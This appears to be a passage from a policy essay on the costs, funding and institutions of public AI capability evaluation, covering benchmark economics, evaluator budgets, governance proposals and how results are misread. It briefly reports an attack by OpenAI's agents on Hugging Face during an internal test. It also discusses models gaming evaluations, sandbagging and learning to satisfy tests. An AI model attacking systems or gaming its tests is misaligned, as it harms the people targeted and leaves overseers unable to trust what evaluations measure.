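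Longer tasks also take longer to build, so models have more time to catch up. METR and Epoch AI developed a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished. The sooner a test stops being useful, the more it costs per month of use. A $1 million test that lasts a year costs about $83,000 a month. If its replacement costs $3 million and lasts six months, it costs $500,000 a month, six times as much.

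### Cheaper ways to test

Many questions in a large benchmark barely help distinguish better models from worse ones, because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. Researchers can use earlier results to find a small set of questions that predicts the full score. tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to cut MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points could take about 600 questions.

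Evaluators can also give every model a short version of the test and only the best models a longer one, as Flash-HELM does. Suppose 30 models each face 10,000 questions, for a total of 300,000. If all of them first answer 200 questions and only the best five then answer the full 10,000, the total falls to 56,000, less than a fifth as many. According to the Flash-HELM paper, HELM could have produced nearly the same ranking with 1/100 to 1/200 of the computing.

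Both methods work better on a fixed test than on one that changes. Nobody knows which new questions are informative until several models have answered them, so each new batch needs a fuller run first. A set of 100 questions is also easier to leak or memorise than one of 14,000. And someone deciding whether the best model is dangerous needs to know what it can do, which a ranking doesn't show.

Agent benchmarks can't be shortened nearly as much. PaperBench has only 20 papers, and each attempt is long, expensive and partly a matter of luck. The best general method so far is to keep only the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, since these separate agents most clearly. This reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Running HAL with eight attempts per task would cost $320,000, and this method would reduce that to between about $91,000 and $160,000, still more than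 twice what HAL's single attempts cost.

This method also drops the hardest tasks, which no agent has passed. These tasks add little to a comparison of today's agents, but a new ability would show up on them first. Evaluators should probably keep some of them, even though this saves less.

Almost nothing can be cut from a test that requires the agent to train models. The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, is an extreme case. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on a single high-end chip, and a full evaluation of a new design requires 80 of these runs, or 960 hours.

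The other way to save money is to reuse results. Ndzomga independently repeated HAL-style tests for $46,000, slightly more than HAL had spent. Some repetition is worth paying for because it can expose mistakes. But someone who wants to study why agents fail could work from existing logs if evaluators published them in a shared format. For agents, using each expensive result twice appears to save about as much as shortening the tests, although Hugging Face argues that reuse would save more than all the shortening methods. Evaluators can do both. Neither helps with a newly released model, which somebody has to test for the first time.

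All of these methods mainly reduce the cost of running the models. If running them is a tenth of the total effort, as Apollo Research estimated, making the runs 3.5 times cheaper would save only about 7% of the budget for a new test. The savings matter most to groups that run benchmarks other people have written.

### What the public evaluators have to spend

Most of the public money comes from Britain. The science department, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2030. In October 2026 the government added £120 million over an unspecified period, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

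The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. It is part of the standards agency NIST, and Congress allocated it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $11 million and reports that the administration requested $28 million for 2027. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* suggests that the centre has since changed its name. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so its funding was producing very little information for the public.

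METR and Epoch AI are non-profits. Impala's database entry *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists METR's expenses as $8.2 million. The entry is labelled 2025 but may describe 2024. METR has probably grown since then, because it said in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Epoch AI received about $10 million in grants during 2025, according to its list of donors. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million, its largest grant so far.

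The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used for the British announcement. The last column is based on three assumptions: AISI spends its extra £120 million over three years, Congress grants CAISI the full request, and Epoch AI spends its large grant over two years. METR's figure stays the same there for lack of a newer one.

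| Organisation | Around 2025 | After the 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | $89 million | $134 million |
| CAISI | $10 million | $28 million |
| METR | $8 million | $8 million |
| Epoch AI | $10 million | $11 million |
| Total | $117 million | $181 million |

### The gap with developers

The figures for developers are much weaker. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Annual Expenses*, which collects numbers from other sources, mentions $6.7 billion of research and development at OpenAI in the first half of 2025 and rates that figure as only partly supported. If OpenAI spent at the same rate in the second half, the total for the year was $13.4 billion. Then

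$13.4 billion / $117 million ≈ 115

so OpenAI alone spent roughly 115 times as much on research and development, computing included, as these four organisations had between them. The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The true gap is larger because the ratio leaves out Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers. AISI also spends money on research other than capability tests, and it does not publish everything it finds. If only a third of its budget went to published capability evaluation, and CAISI's contribution counted as zero, the ratio would be about 280.

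Others make it smaller. The total excludes universities, commercial testers, other governments and most philanthropic grants. It leaves out the 2025 call from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, because no overall figure has been published. Even 30 grants of the maximum $5 million, each over two years, would add only $75 million a year and bring the ratio down to about 70. The total also excludes the free model access that developers give evaluators. However, it counts a little money twice, because AISI is one of METR's donors.

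The largest omission is what developers spend on evaluating their own models. They test each model many times during training, but no reliable figure for the cost is available. If OpenAI spent 1% of its research budget on evaluation, that would be $134 million, more than the four outside organisations had in total. The ratio therefore compares only one developer's research spending with what a few outsiders can spend on checking that work, rather than all spending on building AI with all spending on measuring it. For the narrower comparison, a gap of around a hundredfold seems likely.

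### Why the market may pay too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published evaluation results fit this description well. Suppose a thorough test of medical AI costs $200,000, and 100 hospitals would each save $10,000 by knowing the result. Together they would gain $1 million, five times the cost. But no hospital would pay the full $200,000 by itself, and each has a reason to wait for others to pay.

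An evaluator can solve this problem by selling the results to subscribers, but then the results are no longer public. It can also fund public tests with income from private work, as Gray Swan does. This can succeed for a while, but the public tests then depend on how well the private business does.

Developers have the clearest commercial reason to pay for evaluations, because a good score helps to sell a model, but they are also the ones being tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have chosen. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund and that a neutral body decide who tests whom, so that developers would pay for the tests without choosing the testers.

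But the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to pay. A compulsory fee would avoid this and could be very small. If OpenAI spends the estimated $13.4 billion a year on research, 0.1% of that would be about $13 million, more than METR's reported expenses.

Philanthropy has filled part of the gap. METR accepts free tokens but no money from AI companies, and it does not take donations from employees of the leading developers. Its first large grant was about $17 million, part of a $38 million programme shared with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). At $8.2 million a year, the $17 million would last about two years.

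Donations can leave an evaluator dependent on a single funder. Epoch AI lists about $50 million in grants with stated amounts since 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of it. If that funder changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have to shrink or find more customers. It already does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses all of this and says it prefers projects where it keeps full editorial control.

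Evaluators also compete with developers for the same staff. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, given how fast pay at AI companies has risen. The same grant may therefore pay for fewer researchers now than it would have two years ago.

### Does evaluation need as much money as development?

Running HELM on 30 models cost about $100,000, at a time when training a single leading model could cost $50 million to $100 million. That gap may be acceptable. A crash test also costs far less than designing a car, and nobody thinks the two budgets should match.

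To run the necessary tests, a public programme might spend about $1.3 million a year running HAL four times with eight attempts per task, and about $0.8 million giving ten agents eight attempts each at PaperBench. If running the models were a tenth of the total cost, the whole programme would cost about $20 million a year. That is a lot for a university but well within the $117 million that the four organisations already had.

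This estimate covers only two kinds of test, and the most sensitive ones need more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI with its own high-security computers. It would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's 2026 allocation. Longer tasks would raise costs further every year.

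Adequate public evaluation therefore probably costs between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars a year, at least until tasks become much longer. The objection to spending parity is sound, but it does not justify present budgets, which depend on one British institute for about three quarters of the money.

### Could better tests speed up AI?

A more troubling objection is that developers can use a good test as a training target, in which case its funder has helped create the ability they wanted to monitor. Lambert argues that good benchmarks are scarcer than ways to raise scores. If so, a funder who pays for an excellent benchmark is supplying what developers most lack.

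Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and gives its mathematics benchmark with OpenAI as an example. It accepts this because it prioritizes public understanding. Coefficient Giving, in the later version of its call for proposals, asks for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets".

The call also shows how hard it is to avoid giving developers a commercial target. It favors tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, over tests of general programming skill, which would be more useful as such a target. But measuring automated AI research is one of its top priorities, and according to the call, developers have strong economic reasons to improve that ability anyway.

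A public test adds less if developers would have written a similar one themselves. Rich companies can afford to write their own tests of coding or AI research, so one more public benchmark in these areas probably makes little difference to them. It may matter more to a smaller developer, or in a field that nobody had thought to measure.

Developers can use public tasks with an automatic grader to train their models. If evaluators keep the tasks secret, limit the number of tests and publish only the results, developers learn how well a model did but get little to train on. They can still choose the version that scores best, so the tests still give them some help in improving their models. For tests of dangerous abilities, funders should pay for secret tasks and outside review, even though that costs more than releasing the tasks and letting the public find errors in them for free.

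## Who should run public evaluation, and how its findings reach non-specialists

Secret tasks and outside review work only if some organisation maintains them for years. It has to write new tests, keep the answers secret, get access to each model and explain the results to non-specialists.

### Four proposals

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments should take charge of this work. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends lasting evaluation capacity outside the leading developers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the developers would fund. Taylor criticises that idea and wants CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to publish evaluations alongside its classified work.

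| Proposal | Who would test | Who would pay | What it would produce | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring (2021) | Officials, with universities and companies under contract | Governments | Public rankings of AI systems and data for policymakers | Continuously, after small pilots |
| Independent capacity (RAND, 2026) | Non-profits and public institutes | Public science funders and philanthropists | New tests, secret test sets and a record of performance on real tasks | New questions monthly, key indicators in real time |
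| Industry body (Hassabis) | A new standards organisation | The leading developers | Tests of models that companies volunteer | Up to 30 days before a release |
| Public tier at CAISI (Taylor) | CAISI, with engineers placed inside companies | Congress | Public statements of what a system does reliably, where it fails and what nobody has measured | Throughout development |

Whittlestone and Clark took their model from NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They wanted a constant stream of such results instead of an occasional audit. Governments would set the questions and own the datasets and search tools even when outsiders did the work, so that officials built up their own expertise. They feared that nobody in government would use the measurement office's numbers, so they suggested starting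 with small pilots, each for a department that needed the answer.

They assumed that governments would test only what any customer could buy, and they ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. That assumption is out of date, because an office that worked this way in 2026 would miss the strongest models. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, with legal protection for employees who raise concerns.

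Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without monitoring, companies would increasingly know more than governments, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and industry would fund measurement that suited its interests. The first two predictions fit the events of 2026 fairly well. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it a month after the attack. But the office that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind would probably not have anticipated the attack either, because it happened during a test inside the company.

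In their RAND proposal, Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will arrive too late to inform decisions. They want evaluators to work more like analysts in quantitative finance, who follow many imperfect indicators and update as evidence comes in. They also want governments to agree in advance which results would make them change their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research.

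Agreeing on triggers beforehand seems valuable because officials then know what to do with a result. But a trigger needs a precise definition. If METR's trend holds, then around the end of December 2026 the best models will have an even chance of completing tasks that take people two working weeks. People would then argue about whether that counts as "completing multiweek projects".

Sarma and colleagues name RAND among the organisations whose capacity funders should expand, so they have an interest in the recommendation. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and that people directed and checked the work.

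Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Taylor objects that such a body "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Its staff would depend on the developers for their budget, and the developers would choose which models to submit. The second problem looks more serious. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. But as Taylor describes the AI version, companies would volunteer their models, so a company with a worrying model could withhold it.

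Taylor's own plan also puts evaluators inside companies, though they would work for the government. Taylor draws on the example of chip factories, which measure a wafer after each step because a test at the end can reveal a fault but not which step caused it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a similar plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic could withdraw that access unless a government required it by law.

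Taylor would first use the government's buying power. Federal agencies could require evidence from the public tests before buying an AI system, just as they have long required validation of cryptographic products, which NIST's programme has provided since 1995. This would give companies a reason to take part without a new licensing law, but it would not affect models that a company never offers for sale.

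### What existing evaluators publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results for selected models, the Inspect software and a report on trends. It doesn't publish everything it finds, and it doesn't certify models as safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote in its first year, explained that the science was too young for confident assurances.

The same article describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a write-up. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks probing the model by hand. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of work with outside experts, and sometimes to studies of how much the model helps people. AISI warned that the automated tier is the least accurate. Even so, publishing its results for every major model would give the public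 a regular series, which detailed reports on a few models do not.

CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models in 2025, including DeepSeek's, but has since stopped publishing its research.

The non-profits publish more. METR, for example, maintains its time horizon chart and reviews companies' risk reports. Its capability update for the fourth quarter of 2026, written by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR also published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved. But METR keeps many of its tasks private and can't publish what companies redact.

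Epoch AI publishes short findings that serve both non-specialists and specialists. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* opens with a plain statement that the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A table below gives each model's release date and score, with the score's uncertainty, so specialists can check the claim. Epoch AI's regular scores cover only models that developers have made public.

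None of these organisations combines guaranteed access, secure funding, a duty to publish and independence from developers. AISI has the most money, but companies can refuse it access. The non-profits are the most open, but they depend on donors and on the companies' goodwill.

Statistical offices announce release dates in advance, which makes it hard for a government to delay an awkward unemployment figure. A public testing institute could also publish on pre-announced dates each quarter, listing the models it had tested and those it had asked for and not received. The second list would take almost no work to compile and would show readers where the gaps were. The best arrangement is probably a public institute with a duty to publish this way and a legal right of access to models, plus non-profits that repeat some of its tests. The non-profits could catch its mistakes and preserve some of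 the record if a government closed the institute.

### The OECD's capability levels

A minister who learns that a model scores 166 on Epoch AI's index still doesn't know what the model can do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, therefore describes AI's capabilities in words. It rates AI on nine scales covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and robotics.

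The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes scales that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed and 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. AI should be rated at a level only if it performs reliably at that level. Where no good test exists, experts use their judgement.

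This is the OECD scale for problem solving:

| Level | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve problems that someone has already put into precise terms | Drawing up a schedule, or making a simple diagnosis from test results |
| 2 | Solve problems stated in a field's usual concepts, and predict how a situation will change | An engineering problem that combines quantities with reasoning about space and time |
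| 3 | Turn a problem described in everyday language into a form it can solve | A word problem in a school exam, or an ethical dilemma that someone has described |
| 4 | Notice, in a complex social setting, that there is a problem, and work out an approach | Everyday common-sense problems and some of those in medicine, law or journalism |
| 5 | Identify and solve messy problems that span several fields and affect each other | Detecting bullying and resolving the conflict |

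The OECD rated large language models at level 3 for accepting problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle, and it found them brittle. Older planning software was superhuman at level 2 within narrow fields.

A minister can understand the scale's distinction between a system that solves the problem it is given and one that notices a problem nobody has mentioned. The scale is also based on human abilities, which change slowly, so the OECD does not have to replace it whenever models improve.

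But the levels rank problems by how well defined they are, not by how hard people find them. Taylor mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians state such problems in their field's usual concepts, so the problems seem to belong at level 2. A good teacher who notices a bullied child is working at level 5. A reader told only that the model solves level 2 problems would badly underestimate it.

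The ratings also went out of date quickly. The OECD settled them in November 2024 and planned the first update for the beginning of 2026, with regular updates after that. GPT-4o, one of the models it rated, scores 129 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.2, which came out shortly before the planned update, scores 153. The OECD also planned to survey experts monthly from 2026, which could reveal changes sooner, and to start work in 2027 on tests for the levels that lack them.

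### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, compares models with people at different stages of a career. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. In cybersecurity, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which normally requires about ten years' experience.

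Most readers can picture an apprentice, so these results are much easier to grasp than an index score. The comparison can also lead readers to overestimate a model. A human expert who can do one difficult task can usually do the easier parts of the job too, but a model may not be able to.

The first Trends Report went out of date within months. AISI published its 2026 results on simulated company networks separately, so a minister who relied on the report would have missed how much better AI had become at hacking. A monthly page of updated figures would help more than a longer yearly report.

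### How people misread METR's chart

METR's chart of time horizons is easy to misread because it looks self-explanatory, with dates along the bottom and hours up the side.

The most common mistake about time horizons is to treat them as the time a model can keep working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the 16 hours are how long the task would take a person. Anthropic has explained this correctly elsewhere, in a passage that Ftrain quotes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but even at the 99.9th percentile, a single turn in Anthropic's coding tool lasted only about 42 minutes. The two figures also come from different settings, since users of the tool interrupt the model and it stops to ask questions. Journalists and ministers will surely describe the measure loosely too if a developer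 can.

Readers also overlook the success rate. A manager who sees a dot at 12 hours might give the model 12-hour jobs, although it would probably fail half of them.

The scale of the vertical axis changes the impression as well. On an ordinary axis, steady doubling always looks like a sudden take-off, because the latest doubling fills the top half of the chart. Readers of a chart drawn in 2024 and readers of one drawn in 2026 would both think the take-off had just begun. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the hours by the same factor, the same data form a straight line, which a hurried reader may take for slow and steady progress. METR could show both versions side by side.

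A reader might also mistake a limit of the test for a limit of AI. If several stronger models all scored near the 16-hour ceiling of METR's older tasks, the trend line would seem to flatten only because the tasks could no longer measure improvement.

The chart also measures knowledge, not just stamina. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tend to be easy ones, such as a web search, while the long ones often require specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore move up the chart by learning more about programming, without getting any better at staying on course. "Attention span" is thus a poor description of METR's numbers, though the numbers themselves aren't wrong, because human working time includes both kinds of difficulty.

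A longer caption would prevent several of these mistakes: "This model has an even chance of completing a well-specified software task that would take a new employee 12 hours." A minister could repeat this without misleading anyone, though it is less striking than a headline about a week of human work.

### Why training compute is no longer enough

Lawmakers also have to decide which models their rules cover. Many have based this on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶.

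Compute is an attractive basis for rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to design a test or worry that a model is deliberately underperforming. In its first year, AISI also used compute to help choose which systems to test, though it acknowledged that this could miss some risky ones.

The weakness is that developers keep getting more ability from the same compute. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the statement that many had used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter points out that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. But Kaplan's statement does cover some models that advanced the frontier.

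Under SB 53, a Claude model below the training-compute threshold is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if any of its other models crossed the threshold, but a company whose models all stayed below it would have no such duties.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. To keep covering that ability, lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold at the same rate. Each time they lowered it, the threshold would also cover more models that used older methods and can't do anything dangerous.

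backslashN worries about international agreements for the same reason. Some proposals would have governments monitor every large cluster of AI chips and let research on better algorithms continue openly. If those algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster, monitoring the large ones would no longer be enough.

Rules based on capability would avoid this problem, because a dangerous model would count as dangerous however little it cost to train. Some companies' safety policies already work this way, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But such rules are only as good as the tests, and Open Philanthropy warned in its call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for this role.

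Lawmakers could use a low compute threshold to determine which developers must submit models for testing, since it is easy to apply and works before a model exists. The test results could then determine which safeguards a model needs. Lawmakers would still have to lower the threshold from time to time, but if they set it too low, a harmless model would only have to go through a round of testing.

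### The measurement trap

Once test results decide which rules apply, developers have more reason to influence them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes how a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975. In a cruder example, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly until the test was over.

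Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the trap worse. At Volkswagen, people had to study the test and design a way around it, but a model can learn to satisfy a test without anyone telling it to. A finished model does not normally change while it takes a test, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb an evaluation's lessons while it is still under way. The adaptation usually happens later, when developers train the next version on similar tasks or choose the version with the best score. Secret tasks and limits on retesting can therefore slow this adaptation.

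Better tests help, in their view, but each one will wear out in turn. They therefore want institutions that keep checking their own instruments. Their remedy has three parts:

- **Plan for revision.** Regulators should specify how they will review a measure and who takes part, not only the score a system must reach. The US Food and Drug Administration already has developers of AI medical devices set out in advance how they will change a device and check the changes.
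- **Keep several measures separate.** A model may become safer and less transparent at the same time, and a single combined score would hide this.
- **Learn from failed measures.** When a test stops working, evaluators should ask what its failure shows about how developers and models adapt, and not just write a harder one.

They also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs would include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, leaked answers, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use.

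Such a clause, with a one-year limit, would have required someone to look for faults in SWE-bench Verified by August 2025, six months before OpenAI gave the benchmark up. But a year would have been far too long for ExploitBench, which lasted only a few months. A better clause would require a review after a year or when the best model passes a set score, such as 80%, whichever comes first.

The hardest proposal to carry out is creating a body that mainly evaluates evaluations. Gasser and colleagues cite the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror had the wrong shape because the contractor checked it with a faulty instrument and nobody made an effective independent check. METR already does something similar when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but only with the company's agreement. A permanent body would need its own access and money, and it could develop blind spots too. Several evaluators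 with different funders would provide much of the benefit sooner if they repeated each other's most important tests.

Separate measures are also awkward for a minister who has to decide whether a model may go on sale. One solution is to set a limit for each dangerous ability, so that a safe result on biology can't offset a dangerous one on hacking.

### What benchmarks can still do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, is more hopeful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that they have driven so much progress despite their faults because rankings are more reliable than scores.

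The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. Researchers had tuned their systems to the same test images for years, which risked making the scores meaningless. In 2019 a team at Berkeley collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed. The old scores had overstated the systems' ability but were still usually a reliable way to choose the better one.

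Language models are harder to rank because each developer trains on different data. One model may have been trained on thousands of questions like those in the test, while another has seen none. Hardt and colleagues propose training every model on the same material before the test, so that differences in earlier training matter less. When they tried this on a large set of models and benchmarks, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely.

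The method requires permission to train the model further, which outside evaluators often lack for closed models. It also measures what a model could do after some further training rather than what it can do now. For dangerous abilities, that is often more useful to know, because an attacker may be able to train a model too. A ranking still can't show whether the best model is dangerous, but evaluators can use it to decide which model to examine first.
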